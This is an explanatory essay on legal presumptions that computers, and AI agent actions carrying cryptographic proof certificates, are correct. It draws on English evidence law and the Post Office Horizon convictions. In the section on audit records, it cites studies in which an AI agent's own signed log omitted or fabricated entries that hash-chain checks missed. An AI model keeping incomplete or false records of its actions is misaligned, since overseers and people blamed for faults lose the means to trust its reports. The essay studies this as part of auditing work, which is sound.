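# Legal presumptions that certified AI actions are correct, and their dangers

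## What is a legal presumption, and what is a certified AI action?

A legal presumption is a rule that requires a court to treat a fact as true until someone brings enough evidence against it or, in a few cases, regardless of the evidence. For example, English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly. The UK government invited comment on this rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A certified AI action is something an AI system has done, such as making a payment, that comes with a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfied a stated set of rules. Computer scientists have proposed such proofs and have built them for simple rules. If businesses adopt them, someone may well argue to a judge or regulator that an action with a valid proof was correct, and that anyone who disagrees should have to show why.

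In this invented dispute, a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The firm's policy allows a payment only if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches a purchase order and is at most £10,000. The agent pays £9,600 to supplier 42, and the money reaches a fraudster. The firm accuses the clerk who keeps the supplier records, and offers the agent's valid proof as evidence that the agent was not at fault. The clerk denies any part in the fraud.

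By default, a prosecutor who charges the clerk must prove that she did it, and the firm must prove its claim if it sues her. She does not have to show that the agent failed or find the thief. The question is how far the agent's proof should change these rules.

### Letting the proof in, and weighing it

Admissibility concerns whether a court may consider the proof at all, while weight concerns how far the proof should persuade the court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* lists three conditions for admitting an item. It must be relevant, it must bear on a fact that matters under the law governing the case, and no rule of evidence, such as the rule against hearsay, may exclude it. Relevance is easy to establish. Under the United States' federal rules, evidence need only have "a tendency to make a fact more or less probable". The firm's proof easily meets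 this test because it lowers the probability that the agent paid a supplier number that was not on the list.

Admissible evidence may still be given no weight. A law-course handout, *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, gives the example of an eyewitness whose testimony is admissible but gets no weight because the jury thinks he is lying. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a guide for judges on directing juries, states clearly that only the jury decides how much weight to give evidence in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales.

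One way to measure the weight of evidence, though scholars dispute it, is to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the accused were guilty than if she were innocent. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the accused has type A blood, which matches the blood at the crime scene. If half the suspect population has type A blood, the match is twice as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent.

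If the clerk planted the fraudster's bank details under supplier 42, the agent would find number 42 on the list, pay, and produce a valid proof. It would do exactly the same if an outsider stole her password and planted the details himself. The proof rules out one innocent explanation, that the agent broke its own rules, and to that extent it counts a little against her, but it does not help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

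### Burdens and presumptions

The legal burden is the duty to persuade the court of a fact to the standard the case requires. A prosecutor must make the jury sure of guilt. In a civil claim, the firm would only have to show that its case was more likely true than not. The evidential burden is the lighter duty to bring enough evidence to make a fact a live issue.

The Judicial College gives examples of both evidential and legal burdens falling on a defendant. Someone who pleads self-defence or duress carries an evidential burden. There must be "some evidence" of the defence, and an assertion by the defence barrister is not enough. Once there is such evidence, the prosecution must make the jury sure that the defence is untrue. Someone who pleads insanity or diminished responsibility carries the legal burden and must show that the plea is more probably true than not, so the plea fails if the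 jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, whereas self-defence would succeed.

Presumptions affect these burdens. Once a party proves one fact, called the basic fact, the court takes another, the presumed fact, as true. English law used to have two presumptions about children, which the Judicial College still describes because old offences still come to trial. For offences before 30 September 1998, courts presume that a child who was at least 10 but under 14 could not form a criminal intention. The prosecution can rebut this only by proving, with evidence beyond the act itself, that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. Until 1993 the law also presumed that a boy under 14 was incapable of sexual intercourse, and no evidence could rebut that presumption. A conclusive presumption like this in effect changes what the law requires, so it is hardly a rule about evidence.

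Both of those rules protected the accused, but a presumption in favour of certified actions would disadvantage the clerk. How much it would do so depends on the type of presumption. Suppose the firm has shown that the proof is valid, and the presumed fact is that the agent was not at fault.

| Rule | What the clerk must do | If the evidence about the agent is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| No presumption | Nothing; whoever relies on the agent's good working must prove it | The point goes her way |
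| Rebuttable, with an evidential burden on her | Bring some evidence of a fault, such as another payment that the agent sent to the wrong account | The point goes her way, because her accuser must now prove that the agent was not at fault |
| Rebuttable, with a legal burden on her | Persuade the court that the agent was more probably at fault than not | The point goes against her |
| Conclusive | Nothing she brings can count on this point; she can only dispute the validity of the proof or fight on other ground | The point goes against her |

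Even the conclusive presumption would not convict her by itself, because the prosecutor would still have to prove what she did and what she knew. But once the agent can't be blamed, the most obvious remaining explanation is the person who keeps the supplier records, and a jury would probably notice that.

### From policy to proof certificate

An AI agent here means an AI system that takes actions rather than only giving answers. Its policy is the set of rules, in ordinary or legal language, that it is meant to follow. A machine cannot check ordinary language with certainty, so someone has to write a formal version, called the specification. In the firm's case, the specification might test whether the number 42 appears in a certain file, whether two amounts match, and whether 9,600 is no greater than 10,000.

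When the firm's managers wrote "approved supplier", they presumably meant a real business that a colleague had looked into, with its own bank account. But the specification tests only for a number in a file. The specification gap is the difference between a specification and what the policy, the law or the people affected require.

A proof certificate is a short cryptographic proof, attached to an action, that the action satisfies a stated specification. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes such certificates for agents that do things like approve invoices. He points out that an ordinary digital signature establishes only where a message came from. A signed payment order shows that the agent's key signed it, but not that the payment was within the rules. In his scheme, software turns the specification into equations, and the agent must supply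 a proof that the equations hold before the receiving system will act. The receiving system does not have to trust the agent or repeat its work. The certificate identifies the specification and the action, so nobody can reuse it undetected for a different payment.

The proof can also hide the data behind it, which makes it a zero-knowledge proof. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which one agent proves to another that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. A 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one ordinary cloud processor. It covers one of the three conditions in the firm's policy, and it is small and fast enough to attach to every payment.

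Lawyers also use "certificate" for a document in which a named person vouches for something and can later answer questions about it. One program produces a proof certificate and another checks it, with no person vouching for it.

### Four claims inside the word "certified"

When the firm tells the court that its agent's payment was certified, it could mean that the record of the payment is unaltered, that the program ran as written, that the payment met the specification, or that the payment was right. Different evidence supports each claim, and no claim guarantees another.

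Signatures and hash chains help show that a record is unaltered. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain, provided someone outside holds a copy of the fingerprints to compare. The chain cannot reveal an entry that was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. If the firm's system never recorded the edit that put the fraudster's account under supplier 42, an unbroken chain does not help the clerk.

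Hardware attestation, a signed statement by a secure chip about which program it is running, can support the claim that the program ran as written. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a particular safety filter. They simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, and the check caught every one. But the filter itself recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. They therefore warn developers against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety. Similarly, a payment program with a bug that lets £10,400 through can run exactly as written and still break the specification.

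The proof certificate is strong evidence that the payment met the specification, but it covers only the data that went into the proof. Gopalakrishna says that his proofs tie a statement to a value that the prover has locked in, and cannot by themselves show that this value matches the one in the source records. Gabbay adds that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise or that the software translating it was free of bugs. He writes that the specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone".

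The last claim is that the payment was right, meaning that it was what the policy, the law and the people affected required. No cryptographic technique supports this claim directly. The payment to supplier 42 was not right, since a fraudster has the money, but the other three claims may all be true of it. Conversely, a payment of £10,400 to a genuine supplier, for an urgent repair that a director approved by telephone, breaks the specification but may be what the firm needed.

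### Proving one claim and presuming another

A presumption can cover any of the four claims, and some presumptions assume little beyond the evidence. One example is presuming that a record is unaltered because its signature is valid. Presuming that the data in a valid proof met the specification assumes even less, because the two are nearly the same fact unless the cryptography or the software around it is faulty. The problem arises when a court hears evidence for one claim and presumes a different one. For example, a firm may prove that its payment met the specification, and the court may then presume that the payment was right, or that the fault must lie with a person. This change of claim is harder to notice than the move from age to understanding in the old rule about children, because the word "certified" covers both what was proved and what is presumed.

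*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) offers a test for noticing the switch. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question of fact only if some procedure can reliably recover the answer from its contents. In one of the earlier histories, the clerk planted the bank details, and in the other, an outsider did it with her password. The supplier list, purchase order and certificate are the same in both, so no procedure that uses only the certificate can tell them apart, however good the cryptography. A partial remedy is to state on the certificate which claims it does not support. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes records of changes to public registries that list these claims next to the ones they do support. The firm's certificate could do the same, beginning with who owned the account and who last edited the entry.

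Zhao lets an auditor in this position return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing record. A court has to find for one side, and when the evidence runs out, the burden of proof determines which. Without a presumption, the clerk's accuser loses if the questions the certificate leaves open can't be resolved. If the court presumes from the valid proof that nothing was wrong on the firm's side, and puts the legal burden on the clerk to show otherwise, the clerk loses instead.

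## Why do courts presume that computers work?

English courts began to presume that machines work because proving it every time was a waste of effort. In 1950 a court accepted a speedometer reading without evidence that the speedometer had been tested, and in 1964 another presumed that a set of traffic lights was working. Calling an engineer to every speeding trial would have been expensive and would rarely have changed the verdict, and drivers could still tell the court if they had a reason to doubt the instrument.

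*Castle v Cross* (1984) extended the rule to a machine containing a computer. Police had charged a driver with failing to provide a breath specimen, and their evidence was a printout from an Intoximeter, which measures alcohol in the breath. The magistrates considered the printout inadmissible and dismissed the charge. The Divisional Court, which hears appeals from magistrates, disagreed and treated the printout as real evidence, meaning something the court can inspect for itself, like a knife or a photograph. The Health and Safety Executive's guide *Computer evidence* explains that a machine's output counts as real evidence if the information did not pass through a human mind.

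The judges also approved a sentence from the textbook *Phipson on Evidence*, which said that without evidence to the contrary, courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". Another leading textbook, *Cross on Evidence*, limited the presumption to instruments of a kind commonly known to be in working order more often than not. The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995) records that the judges remarked on the absence of this condition from Phipson's version. A speedometer would easily meet Cross's condition, but a large accounting system might not. Phipson's version let courts presume that such a system was working without first asking whether systems of its kind usually do.

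### Section 69 of the 1984 Act

In the same year Parliament adopted nearly the opposite rule for criminal trials. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept out any statement in a computer-produced document unless the party offering it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

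The section applied both to real evidence and to hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. A prosecutor had to prove the conditions beyond reasonable doubt and could not rely on the presumption. But this was easy to do, because someone whose job put them in a position to know could sign a certificate saying that the computer had been working. The court would usually accept the certificate, though it could require a witness to testify.

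In *R v Shephard* (1992), the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered how much the witness had to know. The case concerned a theft from a shop, where the till rolls showed no sale of the goods. The judges held that a store detective with no technical training could give sufficient evidence that the tills had been working. Lord Griffiths said that it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert", because a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do could usually say whether it was doing it. Christie (2023) argues in *The Law Commission and section 69* that this reading made the section useless as a safeguard. The detective could describe how staff rang up prices, but could not say whether the software had recorded every sale.

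Prosecutors could still fail to meet the section's requirements. In *R v Cochrane* they wanted to prove withdrawals from a cash machine, which relied on the bank's mainframe to check each customer's number. They offered no evidence that the mainframe had been working, and the appeal court set the conviction aside.

*DPP v McKeown* involved another Intoximeter, whose clock was slow. An expert said that the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading, but the Divisional Court held the printout inadmissible because the computer had not been operating properly. In February 1997 the House of Lords reversed that decision and held that section 69 concerned only whether the computer had correctly processed, stored and reproduced the information it received. The result was sensible, but Lord Hoffmann also remarked that nobody "needs [...] expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working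 properly, and much of what followed relied on this assumption.

### The case for repeal

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed in 1995, with good reason, to abolish section 69. In one trial at Isleworth Crown Court not long before, the prosecution's evidence came from three types of computer, which were linked to machines in four English towns or cities and in Oklahoma. The court spent 15 to 20 hours of the five-week trial on section 69. The Commission objected because it thought those hours had not tested the quality of the evidence.

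The section's safeguard was expensive when a lawyer contested it, but in most trials nobody did, and then it achieved very little. The Commission quoted Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer, who had written a book on computers in court. They observed that a data processing manager often swore that a large system had been working properly when he could hardly have known enough about it to say.

It also produced odd results. Someone who had received a computer-generated letter and wanted to use it in court might not know how the sender's computer worked, though their opponent might. An expert could base an opinion on a printout that the court itself could not admit. The Commission also feared that defence lawyers would raise "smoke-screens" by questioning a witness at length about the fallibility of computers in general, without suggesting what had gone wrong with the record in the case. Since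 fraud often leaves no trace except in a computer, strict rules could make much of it impossible to prosecute.

The most important argument for the presumption was that computer faults would be noticed. The Commission relied on a sentence by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who wrote that most computer errors are either "immediately detectable" or come from mistakes in what people typed in. If he was right, section 69 addressed the wrong problem by making people prove that the computer worked, because a malfunction would usually be obvious and the main danger was a clerk typing the wrong figure.

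In its final report of 1997, the Commission recommended repeal without replacement. *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) quotes the report's central paragraphs. The Commission expected the old presumption about instruments to apply to computers and to put an evidential burden on the party who objected. Once there was evidence that the computer might have been faulty, the party relying on its output would have to prove that it had been working, and the prosecution would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission also gave an assurance that courts would interpret the burden so that nobody was convicted merely because the defence had failed to produce evidence of a malfunction "which it was in no position to adduce".

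Most of those who replied to the consultation agreed, including the Post Office (1995), which prosecuted its own branch managers and found section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed the section through section 60 of the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, and the change took effect in 2000. The government's notes to the Act set out the presumption and how to rebut it, but neither the notes nor the Act mentions the assurance about defendants who have no means of finding a fault. That assurance has therefore only ever been a prediction about how judges would behave.

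Nearly all the Commission's arguments are against excluding printouts because a formality wasn't met. A court could accept those arguments, admit a printout, and still not assume that the computer was right. Tapper himself, in a passage the Commission quoted, wanted courts to consider worries about altered records when deciding how much weight to give the evidence, by looking at "the particular record-keeping system involved", which would have meant more attention to the system. The only argument that supports a presumption is the claim that faults are usually noticeable, and critics have concentrated on it.

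### Faults that do not show

Christie went back to the sources. Tapper's sentence about computer error comes from a complaint that a different statute, on civil cases, was too lax because it let in computer records without anyone who could vouch for the data. Kelman and Sizer had criticized the managers' empty assurances to propose fuller ones, covering how the software was tested, who had updated it and how it was secured. Kelman publicly opposed the repeal in 1998. Christie concludes that the Commission misrepresented its experts. He is convincing about the sentence on errors, but the wider charge is less well supported, since the Commission also reported Tapper's view that section 69 itself caused the trouble and that countries without such a rule managed well.

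Ladkin and his three co-authors, all specialists in dependable software, agree with the Commission that section 69 was unworkable, because nobody can prove that every operation of a system of any size is correct. But they reject the claim that errors are mostly obvious or mostly the typist's fault. In the 1990s Intel's Pentium chip made small mistakes in division, and apparently no user noticed until a mathematician compared results from an old machine and a new one. A NASA team looked for a software fault that could make Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly and found none. An expert witness, an engineer, later found one after about three person-years of work, though Toyota disputes that it caused the accidents.

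The example most relevant to courts involved nurses at a hospital in Wales. Their records did not match the hospital's computer records, and prosecutors accused some of them of falsifying entries. The trial collapsed when a technician from the system's manufacturer admitted what had caused the discrepancies. Until then, the corrupted data had looked like evidence of the nurses' dishonesty, and no one had recognised it as a computer fault.

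Some faults also cause failures extremely rarely. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of failures on thousands of the company's computers around the world. He estimated that, in nine software products, about a third of the faults he identified would each make a single machine fail only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. He could detect these faults only because so many machines were running the same software.

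If a product has 100 faults of this kind and runs on 10,000 machines, each machine will fail because of one of them about once in 50 years, and there will be about 200 such failures a year across all the machines. A witness in charge of one machine can therefore honestly swear that it has never gone wrong. Adams's figures are old, and Ladkin and colleagues accept that modern testing would catch most of the faults he counted. They expect the remaining faults to be even rarer but to follow the same pattern. This is their professional judgement, and they offer no newer measurements.

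A record without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ladkin and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. If a system has run for *x* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is about *x*/(*x* + *t*). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only about a 50% chance of running for a second year without failing.

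A defender of the presumption can use the same formula. A year has 8,760 hours, so after a year without a failure, the chance of a failure in any one hour is about 1 in 8,760. The computer was therefore almost certainly working when it made a randomly chosen record. This seems right, and it is why the presumption does no harm in the great majority of cases, where nobody disputes the record.

But courts see records where money is missing or a patient has been harmed, not a random sample, so the useful comparison is between the possible causes. Ladkin and colleagues suggest comparing how often software and people have each caused events of that kind. If software causes *s* of them a year and people cause *h*, the share caused by software is *s*/(*s* + *h*). For example, a chain of shops might have tills that handle 100 million sales a year. If software faults create two false shortfalls a year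 and dishonest staff create six real ones, and the two kinds look the same in the accounts, the software is right 99.999998% of the time but causes a quarter of the shortfalls. A jury with no other evidence could not be sure that an accused member of staff was a thief.

### Working properly for what?

The presumption also requires a definition of "working properly". This is clear enough for a speedometer, because it only measures speed and anyone can check it against a measured distance. Ladkin and colleagues accept that the presumption may be justified for such simple devices. Independent inspectors check traffic lights, and a laboratory can check an Intoximeter's result with a blood test.

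*McKeown* had already shown that even an Intoximeter can be working for one purpose and not for another. This happens all the time with large software. International engineering standards define reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Ladkin and colleagues know of no non-trivial software that meets this definition. They cite estimates of around 30 faults per 1,000 lines of commercial code and about one per 1,000 lines of the best safety-critical code. If "working properly" is read strictly, no large system ever qualifies. A loose reading would include nearly every system, even one that has just produced a false figure. Christie adds that a company may reasonably tolerate errors in its accounts that a criminal court should not.

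It makes more sense to ask whether a particular record is reliable, because a presumption about the computer applies equally to all its records. Ladkin and colleagues point out that a software fault is most unlikely to have invented a long and coherent exchange of emails, but could easily have produced one wrong number in a spreadsheet.

The barrister Stephen Mason, who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, thinks the Law Commission went wrong by reasoning from breath-testing machines. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), he argues that the presumption should apply only to classes of instrument that courts already recognise as generally trustworthy. This is close to the condition missing from Phipson's version. He also insists that the presumption creates only an evidential burden, and that putting a legal burden on defendants would be unfair.

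This burden is light in theory. If prosecutors charged the clerk in the invented dispute and relied on the firm's computer records, she would need only some evidence that the system might have been faulty. But such evidence usually consists of error logs, support tickets and repair records, which belong to the firm. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, writes that few people remarked on the practical difficulty for objectors until the litigation over the Post Office's Horizon accounting system exposed it.

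It is hard to say how often the presumption decides a case. Mason concedes that, apart from road traffic cases, few reported judgments show anyone openly relying on it. He warns against concluding that nobody does, which is fair, because when the presumption works well there is no dispute for a judgment to record. The harm it does is hard to count for the same reason.

### Proving the input and presuming the processing

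The presumption does not by itself make a computer record admissible. Two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which rewrote the hearsay rules for criminal trials in England and Wales, are also relevant.

Section 117 allows statements in business documents to be used as evidence. Someone must have created or received the document in the course of a trade, profession or office, and the person who supplied the information must have had personal knowledge of it, or be reasonably supposed to have had it. If the information went through other people, each of them must have received it in the course of their work. If someone prepared the statement for a criminal investigation or trial, its maker must also be unavailable for one of the reasons listed in the Act, or be unable, as far as can reasonably be expected, to remember the matter. The judge can still refuse a business document if its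 contents, its source or the way it came about make its reliability doubtful. The purchase order for £9,600, which a colleague of the clerk's typed after agreeing a price, would normally qualify.

Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine's representation of fact depends on information that a person supplied, a court cannot admit it as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. For example, a total that a program calculated from handwritten takings is inadmissible until someone proves that the handwritten figures were accurate. The section does not affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

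The prosecution might offer a line from the firm's system reading "paid to approved supplier" to prove that the money went to an account the firm had approved. That line depends on details somebody typed into the supplier list, so section 129 requires proof that those details were accurate. They were not, because the account belonged to a fraudster. The prosecution might also offer a log entry showing that someone used the clerk's password to open the supplier's record at ten past four. The machine generated that entry itself, so section 129 probably does not apply to it, and the court will presume that the logging software was working unless the clerk can point to some reason for doubt.

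English law therefore requires proof of what people put into a computer but presumes that the computer processed it correctly. This fits the Law Commission's belief that typing errors were the main danger. If Ladkin and colleagues are right, the law is less strict about software errors even though they are at least as likely as typing errors to make computer evidence wrong.

### Rules in other countries

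In 1995 the Commission listed Scotland, New Zealand, the United States, Canada and parts of Australia as places with no separate scheme for computer evidence, and it was reassured that it knew of no problems there. But a jurisdiction without special requirements for computer evidence does not necessarily presume that computers work. The Commission's footnotes mention a 1979 Canadian case in which the court admitted a bank's computer records only on proof that the system was reliable, although other Canadian courts had been less demanding. The current statutes differ considerably in what they require before a court may rely on a computer.

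| Country and rule | What the party offering the record must show | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, common law | Nothing about the computer at first | Produce some evidence that it may not have been working; the first party must then prove that it was |
| Australia, Evidence Act 1995, section 146 | That a court could reasonably find the device to be of a kind that ordinarily produces the claimed result when properly used | Produce enough evidence to raise a doubt |
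| Australia, section 147 | That the document belongs to a business's records and the business used the device for its own purposes | The same |
| Canada, Canada Evidence Act, section 31.3 | Some evidence that the system was working, or that the record came from the opponent, or from an outsider in the ordinary course of business | Produce evidence to the contrary |
| United States, Federal Rules of Evidence 901(b)(9) and 902(13) | Evidence that the process gives an accurate result, from a witness or in a qualified person's written certificate | Challenge the certificate before trial and the record's weight at trial |
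| India, Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, section 63 | A signed certificate, for a copy or printout | Object to the record if there is no certificate, or dispute what the certificate states |

Australia's law is the closest to England's. Section 146 still ties the presumption to the kind of device, so a party relying on unusual software may first have to explain what it ordinarily does. Section 147 drops that requirement for business records, but it does not apply to documents produced for a lawsuit or in connection with a criminal investigation. It could therefore cover the firm's daily payment log, but not a report the firm produced for the police.

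Canada added its rule in 2000, the year England's repeal took effect. The first of its three routes repeats much of the wording of section 69 but sets a lower standard, because the evidence need only be capable of supporting a finding that the system was working. The third route depends on who is offering the record. A public prosecutor could use it for a firm's records, since the firm would not be a party to the case. A company prosecuting with its own records, as the Post Office did, would have to produce some evidence about its system.

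The American rules contain no presumption that computers work. Under rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a record by giving evidence of the process that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. The bar is low because the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably accept the evidence. Parties often authenticate ordinary business records in simpler ways. Since December 2017, rule 902(13) has allowed a written certificate in place of a witness if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect it. The certificate establishes only that the record is what the party claims, so the opponent can still object that the record contains hearsay or argue that it is wrong.

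India has gone furthest in requiring formal proof. In 2000 it adopted conditions much like those in a 1968 English statute on civil evidence, which England had already abandoned. The Supreme Court of India held in 2014, and confirmed in 2020, that a party offering a copy or printout of an electronic record must produce a signed certificate. A party who brings the original device to court doesn't need one. A party who cannot get a certificate from the person holding the computer may ask the court to order one, which addresses the Law Commission's concern about people who receive documents from someone else's system.

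India's current statute, which replaced the old one in July 2024, requires the person in charge of the computer and an expert to sign a certificate that gives the record's hash, or digital fingerprint. A matching hash is good evidence that the court has the same file the signatories examined, but the hash would still match if the software had already put a false figure in that file.

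## What part did the presumption play in the Horizon convictions?

Horizon is the computer system the Post Office installed in its branches in 2000 to record sales and keep accounts. Over the next 15 years, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran those branches because Horizon's records showed a shortfall. In many cases there is no good reason to think any cash was missing. The presumption that computers work applied to nearly all of these cases, so its critics cite them more than any others. But the Post Office also withheld what it knew about Horizon's faults, and people still disagree about which of the two caused the convictions.

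The Court of Appeal describes how Horizon worked in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). The system, which the technology company Fujitsu ran, recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster, who was in charge of the branch, counted the cash every day. At the end of each trading period, which at first lasted a week, the sub-postmaster had to declare the accounts complete before the branch could start a new one.

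Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. A sub-postmaster could ring a helpline, but the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as a debt even if the sub-postmaster had challenged it. Some people paid with their own or borrowed money. To be able to open the next day, others declared cash they did not have, which is the crime of false accounting.

The Post Office itself brought some 700 prosecutions, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, also used Horizon evidence, and the public inquiry into the scandal estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in all. The charges were usually theft, fraud or false accounting. In the cases that the Court of Appeal later called "Horizon cases", Horizon's figures were the only evidence that money was missing.

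### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

In 2019 the High Court examined 29 alleged faults in Horizon, and its *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) explains many of them. One of the simplest appeared in 2003. A sub-postmaster received £13,910 in cash and entered it under the wrong stock unit, which is a subdivision of a branch's accounts. He tried to reverse the entry to bring the figure back to zero. But the software added the amount instead of subtracting it, so the accounts showed £27,820, twice the cash he had received. Fujitsu's programmers had introduced the error while fixing a different one. The first explanation on record was that the sub-postmaster had made a mistake.

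The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, affected transfers of cash between stock units. In the first version of Horizon, each counter in a branch kept its own copy of the records, and a program called Riposte copied new entries to the other counters. Sometimes Riposte failed to release a lock, and the copying stopped. A second counter might then have no record of a completed transfer, and the branch could enter it again, which made the accounts count the same cash twice. In February 2006 Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote in an email that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

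The third example is from Dalmellington in Scotland, where a sub-postmaster was moving £8,000 to a small part-time branch in 2015. A program that logged users out had failed to close an earlier process, so the screen for accepting the cash stayed open with its "enter" key still active. The sub-postmaster pressed the key three more times, and each time Horizon recorded another £8,000. This brought the recorded total to £32,000, which was £24,000 too high.

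Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases of the same fault since 2010. Neither company had known that it was a bug. The Post Office argued in court that an outsider could not tell this fault from a person accidentally entering the same cash twice. Mr Justice Fraser replied that this helped the sub-postmasters' case. When the Law Commission recommended the presumption, it relied on the belief that most computer errors are either obvious or the typist's mistake. This bug is strong evidence against that belief, because for five years it looked exactly like a typist's mistake.

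These examples do not prove that a particular bug caused a particular conviction. The Post Office corrected all the known effects of the 2003 fault, and no sub-postmaster is known to have had to pay for the Dalmellington fault. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, Fraser found evidence that 22 bugs had a lasting impact on branch accounts, but he counted errors that the Post Office later corrected as "lasting". He established a real risk that any given shortfall was false. By the time anyone looked for the cause of an old shortfall, the detailed data was often gone.

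### Who could see the faults

When a sub-postmaster's complaint reached Fujitsu's technical staff, they opened a record called a PEAK. Information from these records went into the Known Error Log, which listed Horizon's faults, their symptoms and what to do about them. Fujitsu also kept audit data, a record of every key that branch staff pressed. The Post Office had a contractual right to all these records. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had given a defendant a PEAK or an entry from the Known Error Log.

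Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could also remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that a transaction they inserted would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. A defendant who said "I didn't enter that" might therefore have been telling the truth, even though the record appeared to show otherwise.

A 2010 note records how staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu responded to a bug that made a discrepancy vanish from a branch's screen while leaving it in the central accounts. About 40 branches were affected at that point, and nobody had told them. The staff considered three remedies, one of which was to alter the branches' figures remotely. According to the note, this could raise questions about "tampering". The note also listed the risks of the bug becoming widely known, including that it could give branches "ammunition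 to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

In August of the same year, Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote a report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop.

### Lee Castleton's signed accounts

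Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire. In early 2004 his accounts began to show less cash than Horizon had calculated, and he rang the helpline repeatedly. The Post Office sued him for the money. According to the *Typed Transcription of Recording of Hearing in HQ05X02706*, its barrister told the judge at the trial in December 2006 that the shortfall had grown from £4,230.97 in the first week to £22,963.34 eight weeks later. The barrister also pointed out that Castleton had signed the accounts showing the losses.

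Those signatures mattered because of the kind of claim the Post Office brought. The High Court's *Judgment of Post Office v Lee Castleton* (2007) describes it as a claim on an "account stated". Under this rule, someone who handles money for another person and gives them a statement of account is held to that statement unless he can show that it is wrong. Castleton accepted that he had a duty to account to the Post Office, so it could rely on the figures he had signed and did not have to prove independently that any cash was missing.

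Castleton had no lawyer at the trial. He told the judge that the Post Office could alter accounts electronically and had sometimes done so, according to the *Transcript in The High Court of Justice Queen's Bench Division*. He had no documents to prove it, though Fraser made a similar finding about Fujitsu 13 years later. Anne Chambers, who had written the email about the Callendar Square bug ten months earlier, testified for the Post Office that she had found no sign of a system problem at Castleton's branch.

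Castleton lost his case. According to an internal Post Office summary published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the judge found no flaw in Horizon, put the burden of proof on Castleton because he had produced the accounts, and ordered him to pay £25,858.95. The costs of the case came to more than ten times that amount, and he went bankrupt.

The presumption about computers had little to do with the result. It would have put only an evidential burden on Castleton, whereas the rule about accounts gave him the legal burden of persuading the judge that his figures were wrong. He had signed those figures partly because the branch could not carry on trading on Horizon until he did.

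In later advice, included in the *Series of documents and emails following Post Office Limited v Castleton*, the Post Office's barrister recommended that it require every suspended sub-postmaster to produce a final account, so that it could rely on "the reversal of the burden of proof" and would not need to call its auditors to prove the loss.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. She later said that discrepancies appeared every day of her training there, although the trainer had watched each transaction. When the trainer rang the helpline in the second week about a shortfall of roughly £200 and followed its instructions, the shortfall doubled. The Court of Appeal called this "a striking instance of a problem with Horizon" and noted that the trainer could have confirmed it. The Post Office said it had no record of the call.

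By 2008 the apparent shortfall was about £74,000. Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft, for which a jury tried her at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Unlike Castleton, she had lawyers and a computer expert, Charles McLachlan. He could describe ways Horizon might have failed, but he had not seen the Known Error Log. When her lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected because their contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year and extra data was expensive. The lawyers asked the judge more than once to stop the case because they lacked material, and he refused.

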